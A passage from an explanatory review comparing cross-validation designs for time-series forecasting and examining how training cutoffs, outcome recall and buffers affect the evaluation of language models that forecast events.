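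A statistical test classed 31 of the 62 series as stationary. On these, shuffled K-fold had the best average rank, with the repeated holdout second. On the other 31, shuffled K-fold was among the worst, and the two holdouts were the best. The journal version, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* (2020), uses 174 real series and again favours the repeated holdout for non-stationary series.

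These results are good evidence against shuffling a series that changes, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the designs. Average ranks don't show how far apart two designs were. The 62 series also aren't independent, because 13 come from one set of air-quality measurements in an Italian city and 10 are shares in aerospace companies over the same four years.

The definition of the true error may also have favored the holdouts. For a series of 3,000 values, the final model trained on 2,100 and then forecast the next 900 without refitting. The single holdout did the same on a smaller scale, with 1,470 training values and 630 test values, so both measure how well a model forecasts as its training data gets older. If the user refitted the model every day, the true error would be lower in a changing series, and a sequential design that refits often might come closest to it.

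Hewamalage and colleagues also object that the models did nothing to deal with changes in the series, and that comparing tests of poor models is of limited value. That seems too harsh, since Cerqueira and colleagues differenced about half of the series (replaced each value with its change from the previous one), which removes trends. One remedy for such changes is to remove any predictable trend or season first. If the remainder is stationary, K-fold may be fine for it.

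Hewamalage and colleagues prefer rolling-origin evaluation for long series. For short ones, they recommend K-fold after the forecaster has dealt with changes in the series and checked the residuals. Cerqueira and colleagues found less reason to treat short series differently, because varying the length of their artificial series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect on how well the designs estimated the error.

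Cerqueira and colleagues also summarise two related comparisons. Mozetič and others tested tweet sentiment classifiers on several large, time-ordered collections. The best form of cross-validation and the best sequential test did equally well, but shuffled cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation. As with the 62 series, cross-validation understated the error and the sequential tests overstated it. Oliveira and others studied forecasts for data spread over both space and time. They found both cross-validation and sequential tests usable, and recommended using blocks for cross-validation.

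### Series that change slowly

Nobody knows how much the underlying rule changed in a real series, so *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) uses artificial autoregressions with controlled changes in level, coefficients or variance over time. Each setting had 1,000 series of 10,000 values. Schnaubelt fitted models on the first 80 percent of each series, treated their error on the last 20 percent as the true error, and compared eight designs for estimating that error from the first 80 percent.

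The table shows the typical miss of five designs, meaning the gap between the estimated and true error, for a linear regression on the five latest values. Schnaubelt measured error as the percentage of variance that the model fails to explain, so a miss of 3 could mean an estimate of 47 percent when the true error is 50 percent.

| What changes | Last 10 percent | Shuffled 10-fold | Blocked 10-fold | Rolling origin | Growing window |
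|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| The level jumps | 10.4 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| The coefficients shrink by 10 percent | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| The coefficients jump | 8.5 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| The coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

In Schnaubelt's version of the rolling origin, each model forecasts everything after its training data, so the latest values count several times. In the growing window, each model forecasts only the next block.

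Cross-validation was the best choice when nothing changed, though it was only slightly better than the growing window. When the coefficients shrank or jumped, it was clearly worse than the designs that keep the data in time order. It did well again when the coefficients moved in cycles, probably because the whole series then contains conditions like those of the test period.

A simplified version of Schnaubelt's approximation for a first-order autoregression explains much of this. If we ignore changes within the training window, a model that trains on $n$ values when the coefficient is $\varphi_{\text{train}}$, and forecasts when it is $\varphi_{\text{test}}$, has an extra error of about

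$$\left(\varphi_{\text{test}}-\varphi_{\text{train}}\right)^2 + \frac{1-\varphi_{\text{train}}^2}{n},$$

as a share of the variance. The first part is the cost of an outdated coefficient, and the second is the cost of estimating it. With $\varphi_{\text{train}} = 0.9$ and 1,000 training values, the second part is 0.0002. If the coefficient has since moved by 0.05, the first part is 0.0025, about 13 times as large. The two are equal at only 76 training values.

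With more data, a forecaster should therefore worry less about wasting it and more about change over time. Schnaubelt's simulations support this. When the coefficients shrank by 10 percent over the series, cross-validation was the best choice for series shorter than about 2,000 values, and the blocked form did especially well. With 10,000 values, the designs performed similarly when the coefficients shrank by less than about 6 percent. Sequential designs were best between 6 and 18 percent, and a single test on the last block was best beyond that.

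In the row for jumps in level, shuffled cross-validation understated the error by 10 points on average, compared with 3 for the blocked form, but leakage may not be the main reason. The score depends on how much the test values vary, as the $R^2$ of the Chevron model does, and shuffled test values include all the jumps.

The same problem appears in the icebreaker's fuel data. Chittamuru and colleagues compared three cross-validation schemes that respect time. In the blocked scheme, nearly every model had a negative $R^2$, yet the typical error in litres was often the lowest of the three. For XGBoost with one set of inputs, it was 59 litres per hour, against 72 and 86 in the other two. The choice of error measure can therefore change the result of comparing designs, and errors in litres are easier to compare across test periods than $R^2$.

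Schnaubelt also tested the designs on shares in the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2015. The models predicted whether a share would do better than the median share that day, using 1,000 random samples of 250 companies over 1,000 days. All eight designs made the models look too accurate. For random forests, shuffled cross-validation overstated accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on average, and the rolling origin by 0.2. Models of this kind typically reach an accuracy of about 54 percent, so 0.9 points is more than a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

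### Choosing a model is a different task

Many forecasters use these tests only to pick the best of several models, and for that the error estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose model A has a true error of 1.00 and model B 1.10. A test that understates every error by 30 percent gives 0.70 and 0.77, so the forecaster still picks A.

An unbiased test can do worse if it is noisy. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the two are independent, the forecaster picks the wrong model 24 percent of the time. Forecasters usually test both models on the same points, so the estimates tend to be too high or too low together. If their correlation is 0.9, the forecaster picks the wrong model about 1 percent of the time. Schnaubelt therefore recommends low bias for estimating a model's error and low variance for choosing between models.

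Bias makes model selection unreliable when it differs between models, as bias from leakage usually does. In the seven-day forecasts, a good linear model has an error of about 0.77γ with or without shuffling. A model that copies the answer from the most similar row has a true error of about 1.5γ, but under shuffling its measured error can fall towards 0.20γ, so the forecaster would pick it even though its true error is about twice the linear model's.

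Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) measured both abilities for neural networks trained on many series at once, in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*. They tested 10 kinds of network on 11 collections with 5,776 series in total, on subjects such as tourism, traffic and electricity. The usual test trains a network on the earlier part of every series and tests it on the later part. Their alternative trains it on the earlier part of some series and tests it on the later part of others.

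In the main experiment, 30 percent of the series appeared only in the final test and were not used to train or choose models. This imitates a retailer that keeps adding products. The errors below are divided by the error of a simple seasonal forecast, and the counts cover 11 collections with three random starting points each.

| Test design | Average miss of the error estimate | Estimates that were too low | Times it picked the best network | Final error of the picked network |
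|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by time only | 0.109 | 32% | 9 of 33 | 0.883 |
| One split by series | 0.141 | 37% | 12 of 33 | 0.858 |
| 5-fold by series | 0.124 | 26% | 8 of 33 | 0.877 |
| Five random subsets of series | 0.140 | 27% | 10 of 33 | 0.857 |

The split by time gave the most accurate error estimates but led to the worst final forecasts. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque conclude that accurate estimates don't guarantee a good choice of model. They suggest that testing on unseen series favors networks that handle new patterns.

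The evidence that the other designs choose better networks than the split by time is weak, however. The difference between 9 and 12 correct picks out of 33 could easily be chance. Much of the difference in final error comes from the weather collection, which has only 21 series. There, the networks chosen by the split by time had an error of 1.115, compared with 0.920 to 0.976 for the other designs. Without the weather data, the average error is 0.850 for the five random subsets, 0.859 for the split by time and 0.870 for the 5-fold design.

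When the training data included all the series, the split by time gave the best error estimates and led to the lowest final error, 0.849, against 0.859 to 0.871 for the designs that split by series. A retailer with a fixed range of products therefore has no clear reason to split by series. A retailer that adds products every month may have one, because its model will have to forecast products that were not in the training data, and a split by series tests that.

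### Most of the evidence is one step ahead

In the tests on the 62 series and in Schnaubelt's autoregressions, the models forecast only the next value and always received the latest one. The results may not hold at longer horizons, where a model can gain much more by copying the answer from a neighbouring training point. Shuffled K-fold could do well on 31 stationary series one step ahead and fail badly on the same series a week ahead.

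The gaps in these studies also suit only short horizons. Cerqueira and colleagues made the gap as long as the number of past values in the model's input. If the target were the sum of the next 20 days' values, training and test targets on either side of a short gap would still overlap.

The study of many series is an exception, since its networks forecast 4 to 14 steps ahead. But it averaged the error over all those steps, and in every design the test data came later than the training data, so it doesn't show whether shuffling is safe at those horizons.

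Someone with a long series can repeat the 62-series experiment on their own data, at the horizon they need. For a 14-day horizon, they would set aside the last 30 percent of the series, estimate the error from the rest with several designs, and see which estimate comes closest to the error on the part set aside. One series gives only one comparison, so a company with hundreds of similar series would learn much more from the experiment.

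## Does closeness to the training cutoff flatter language models that forecast events?

A language model asked for the probability of a ceasefire by New Year has learned from text, not from a numerical series that can be divided into training and test data. The nearest thing to a split is the training cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Testers usually score such models on events from after the cutoff, often only a few months after it.

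### Forecasting events that have already happened

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts and wait for the outcomes, but that can take years. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual shortcut. If a model's training text ends in January, a tester can ask it in December about events from that spring and score the answers immediately, as long as the model can't look up the outcomes online.

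Some testers let the model search, but only in material dated before a chosen day. *OracleProto* (2026), a system for such tests, relies on the training cutoff to limit what the model's parameters can contain and on a date filter to limit what the model can look up. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, uses "parametric leakage" for outcomes in the training text and "feature leakage" for later information in the inputs.

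Date filters on ordinary search engines are unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, as they may have been, their ranking probably reflected later events.

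Most of these studies use the Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues also used for political forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because even the score from always forecasting the base rate depends on how often the answer is yes. A model's score can therefore improve or worsen after its cutoff just because the mix of questions changed.

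### Recall, background and horizon

Suppose a model's stated cutoff is 30 June, and we ask it whether a certain minister will resign by 31 July. If the training text actually runs into August, it may include reports of the resignation, and the model could recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. This is the crudest form of dependence leakage, because the answer itself is in the training data.

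The model may also have read about the minister's scandal in June. That advantage is fair, because any forecaster on 1 July would know about the scandal too, but it shrinks for events further past the cutoff. A model with the same cutoff that has to forecast a resignation in the following July may not even know who is in office.

The horizon matters too, because an event a month after the cutoff leaves only a month for something unexpected to happen. For a model without search, the forecast origin is the training cutoff, no matter when someone asks the question. The horizon then equals the training–test distance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the horizon from that of background knowledge. A model that can search news up to yesterday has a one-day horizon for today's events, even if its training text ended a year ago. It resembles numerical models that receive each new observation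 without being refitted.

Forecasts can become more accurate when a tester moves only the search date closer to the outcome. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, built a benchmark of 345 resolved questions with an archive of dated articles. They gave three models a search tool, had them map out causes, and varied the latest date the models could search. Accuracy was about 62 to 65 percent when that date fell in the first third of a question's open period, and 77 to 80 percent when it was one day before the outcome.

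The horizon, or time between forecast and outcome, can also change whether a model or a prediction market looks more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), forecasts by both became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market was the most accurate shortly before the outcome because its prices reflected breaking news faster.

A test soon after the cutoff can also cover only short horizons. If a model's training data ends in June and the test takes place in December, every question must have an answer by December. A question about the next ten years can enter the test only if something settled it early. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is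 no. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and they recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

### A jump at each model's own cutoff

The best evidence for recall comes from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 477 tournament questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff and 276 after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones.

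The later questions might have been harder, so Li, Wang and colleagues also scored the website's human forecasters, using only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. The forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for them. Neither the people nor the models did much better than 50–50 guesses on the later set.

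The models also got worse at different dates. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff around the end of that year. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Background knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump at each model's own cutoff suggests that the models had been recalling outcomes from their training data.

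The jumps appeared even though the prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Across all nine models, this instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between earlier and later questions. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, where the news had covered the outcomes heavily. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help catch the leak, since over 98 percent of the explanations didn't mention later events. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that testers should not use events from before the cutoff at all.

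This is conclusive evidence against testing on questions from before the cutoff. It is much weaker evidence on whether a question one month after the cutoff is easier than one a year after it, because the main comparison groups all 276 later questions together.

### Three thousand betting questions without a jump

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no such jump. They gave four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after 29 June 2025. They left out the six months in between as a safety margin. All four Claude models scored slightly better on the later half.

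| Model | Stated or estimated cutoff | Questions to end of 2024 | Questions from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |

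The second column shows a flaw in the design. Three of the four Claude models, all but Opus 4.1, have cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so they may have read about some of the events in the supposedly unseen half.

The later questions also seem to have been easier. The Qwen models can't have read about any of them, yet their scores improved by 0.021 and 0.030, about as much as the scores of the Claude models. Easier questions could therefore hide a loss of recall, but only one much smaller than 0.13.

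Differences in the kinds of questions asked probably explain most of the disagreement. Many Polymarket questions concern cryptocurrency prices or sports results, which the training text may hardly mention, while questions in Metaculus tournaments are often about wars, treaties and elections. Li, Li and Cong found slight evidence of this in their data. Before the cutoff, the most heavily traded questions were no harder for the Claude models than the others, but after it they were harder. Recall would produce this pattern if it helped mainly with famous events.

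On the later half, the four Claude scores lie within 0.009 of each other and are only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the 0.216 that always giving the average share of yes answers would have scored. With differences this small, even a little recall could determine which model scores best.

### A decline over five years

If models forecast events near the cutoff better because they know more of the background, their accuracy should fall steadily as events get further from the cutoff. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) tested this in *Are LLMs Prescient?* with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that language models write from each day's news. They tested eight models without search on 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

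Average accuracy fell from 64.68 to 50.74 percent on true-or-false questions over the period, and from 58.30 to 51.69 percent on multiple-choice questions. Dai and colleagues report these as declines of 21.55 and 11.33 percent, which are relative to the starting accuracy. The falls are about 14 and 7 percentage points.

Much of the decline came before the cutoffs, on questions about events that the models' training data could have covered. The table gives the average yearly change in accuracy, in percent, for the five models with a known cutoff.

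| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8 | −12.4 | −6.3 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −4.2 | −18.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.4 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −4.1 |

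The decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, which is close to what chance would give. The strongest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the eight models. Its true-or-false accuracy fell from 74 percent in 2023 to 64 percent in 2024, but the questions cover only eight months after its cutoff.

The overall fall had several causes besides lost forecasting ability. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a wrong answer, and two Mistral models refused so often that their true-or-false accuracy dropped below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Between 2020 and 2024, average accuracy fell by 11.9 points across all eight models, but by 9.5 points when those two are excluded.

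Nearly all the models, including those with much later cutoffs, also declined faster from about September 2021, which suggests a shared cause. Dai and colleagues suspect that common collections of training text contain more material from before that date than after it.

In another test, the models received the article each question came from, so they only had to read the answer, not forecast it. Accuracy rose to around 90 percent, but for most models it still declined over the years. That part of the decline can't be a loss of forecasting ability.

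Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80 percent of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in how the questions were written. They also estimate that more than 90 percent of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One, for example, is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

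Paleka and colleagues' objections cast more doubt on the accuracy levels than on the trend, unless the shortcuts became rarer over time. Daily Oracle is therefore decent evidence that models know less about recent events than about older ones, but weak evidence that the months just after the cutoff are especially easy to forecast.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, looked for the same effect on 2,256 Metaculus questions and found no systematic advantage near the cutoff. Performance often stayed flat or changed inconsistently as questions got further from the cutoff. They take this as a sign that forecasting needs abilities beyond access to knowledge, such as reasoning about uncertain events.

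A simpler explanation is that the models had little skill to lose. The study tested 13 small models, from GPT-2, with a cutoff in 2017, to OLMo-2 7B, with a cutoff in 2023. Each model was given between 145 and 401 yes-or-no questions, and accuracy ranged from 21 to 67 percent. If a model can't forecast next month, its accuracy can't fall much by next year. The study's modified Brier score also compares a model's confidence with a figure derived from the website's human forecasts instead of the outcome, so its scores aren't comparable with the others in this section.

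### Questions already open at the cutoff

An event that happens after the cutoff can still have a long history before the cutoff. Chi and colleagues therefore dropped every question that was already open at a model's cutoff, even if its outcome came later. They applied this rule to 120 questions that the models had to answer without search.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell 7.1 points, from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell 10.6 points, from 65.0 to 54.4 percent. GPT-5.4 lost 16.4 points. The two Gemini 3 models lost less than 2 points each, but their cutoff was earlier and the rule removed only 12 of their questions.

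These drops are smaller than the difference between the two kinds of question, because the first figure for each model is an average over both. We can also use the published totals to work out the accuracy on the dropped questions alone.

| Model | Cutoff | Open before the cutoff | Accuracy on these | Opened after the cutoff | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 65 | 83% | 55 | 53% |
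| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 52 | 79% | 68 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 52 | 69% | 68 | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 12 | 75% | 108 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 12 | 83% | 108 | 66% |

Memorised facts probably don't fully explain the difference, although Chi and colleagues attribute it to them. Most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, months after the cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and the DeepSeek models, so these models can't have read those outcomes.

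Language models may have read a lot about the questions, though, including other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that since May 2023, bettors on the website Manifold had been predicting whether an AI would win a medal at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their predictions. A model trained on such pages could repeat the crowd's probability without doing any forecasting of its own.

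The dropped questions may also have been easier. Questions that stay open for many months are often about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and the answer is usually no. Scoring GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, on GPT-5.4's 65 dropped questions would help settle this. If GPT-4o also did much better on them than on the rest, they were easier for reasons unrelated to GPT-5.4's cutoff.

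### When the background is wrong

Background helps only if the model remembers it correctly. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recall the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket questions that closed in 2023 and 2024. For each question they studied, they found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and checked how well the model remembered those.

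Models made larger errors when they misremembered more of the ten similar cases. A model's Brier score was about 0.02 worse for each case it recalled with the wrong outcome instead of partly correctly, but only about 0.007 worse for each case it couldn't recall at all. Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that misremembering a case harms a forecast more than not remembering it.

A Brier score requires a known outcome, so this analysis presumably rests on markets that had closed by January 2025. The models could have read about those outcomes, so the analysis measures memory as much as forecasting. For 1,350 markets that were still open, Bhaskara and colleagues could only compare the models' forecasts with the market price. Better recall of similar cases was associated with forecasts closer to the price, but the link was weaker, and it disappeared when they used a different measure of distance.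 They also note that both recall and forecasts may be better on subjects that the training text covers well.

The result still matters for the months around the cutoff. Dai and colleagues suspect that training text covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, since people are still writing about them online. If so, a model's most recent knowledge could also be its least reliable, which might reduce the advantage of being close to the cutoff.

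### Where does the training text end?

All of these comparisons depend on knowing the cutoff, and stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues explain that developers publish the date to warn users about outdated answers, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. Data that developers collect after the main training run, such as people's ratings of answers, and the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot can both contain later information. The instructions for one version of Claude reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

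A model can also have information that its answers don't reveal. GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November meeting.

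A declared cutoff can also be later than the date at which a model's knowledge starts to decline. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its answers got much worse from September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. Its declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop, but the first came almost two years earlier.

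With this method, a refusal doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because developers train many models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95 percent of the questions about events after December 2024.

Even researchers who look up a model's official cutoff date can report different dates. Li, Li and Cong list January 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Bhaskara and colleagues list early 2025.

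If the training text runs past the stated cutoff, the model can recall some of the answers, which makes its forecasts look too accurate. Suppose a test has 100 questions from each of the twelve months after the stated cutoff, but the text really ends three months late. If the model scores 0.11 on the months it has read about and 0.24 on the rest, as in the Metaculus study, where lower is better, its overall score is about 0.21. The model would look 14 percent more accurate than it is. If the text ends before the stated cutoff, the model is forecasting further ahead than the tester believes, so its score understates its skill.

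### What a buffer can do

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving out questions from the first few months after the stated cutoff. Extending this buffer to the model's release date is safer still, because a model whose parameters don't change can't contain information from after that date. In the example above, a three-month buffer would give the correct score of 0.24.

Both a buffer and a gap in a numerical series separate the training data from the test data, but they leave less data to use. Chi and colleagues' filter left 55 questions for GPT-5.4, so its accuracy of 53 percent has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. Li, Wang and colleagues add that the newest models have the fewest usable questions, and that a fair comparison of several models needs questions from after the latest cutoff of any of them. Even on those questions, the model with the latest cutoff has the most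 recent background knowledge. That advantage is useful to someone choosing a model today, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

A forecaster creates a gap by deleting training points. A tester can't do this to a finished language model, so they create a buffer by deleting test questions instead. The length of a gap depends on how quickly the dependence in the series fades, but a buffer has to be long enough to cover the uncertainty about when the training text ends, which autocorrelation doesn't measure.

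A gap before the test block can also make a numerical test too hard, by withholding values that the forecaster would have in real use. A buffer that ends at a language model's release date doesn't have this problem, because nobody outside the company could have used the model earlier. It makes the test more like real use, but a mismatch remains if people use the model for two years and the test covers only the first three months after release.

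A buffer can't remove answers that were known before the event. One Daily Oracle question asks how many American states the total eclipse of April 2024 would cross. Astronomers had worked that out long before, so a model with a cutoff years earlier could have learned the answer from its training data. A buffer also doesn't stop a model from repeating old human forecasts about a question that was already open at the cutoff.

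### Training on events and reporting by horizon

The problem also arises in training when developers teach a model to forecast by giving it past questions with their answers. If the model first learns who won an election and then practises predicting who will win the primaries, it can work out the second answer from the first.

Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead. Suppose the training text ends in December and the model then practises on the following year's questions in order. By the time it reaches November's questions, it has learned the outcomes up to October, so it practises forecasting one month ahead rather than eleven. Paleka and colleagues would like a way to penalise memorising particular events, but don't offer one.

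*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests training on past events that a model can't recall, whatever their date. Its example is predicting which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks. Without special training, language-model systems did no better than chance, even though they knew the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model chose correctly in 77 percent of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff. It is still unclear whether this kind of training improves forecasts of other events.

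Paleka and colleagues also want results broken down by horizon, which few studies do. Li, Li and Cong acknowledge that their main results treat an event a few weeks after the cutoff the same as one many months after it. For a model without search, a study would need to report the time from the cutoff to each outcome. For a model with search, it would also need to report the time from the search date to the outcome, because the two intervals can differ by a year or more.

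Testing on one period is also not enough, because a single event can decide many answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 American election, where a model that assumed one winner would do very well or very badly on many questions about 2025. They recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, much like the moving origins of a rolling test. A tester can change the date limit on a model's search, but the model has still been trained on data up to its cutoff. Moving the cutoff requires another model, which will usually also differ in size and training method.
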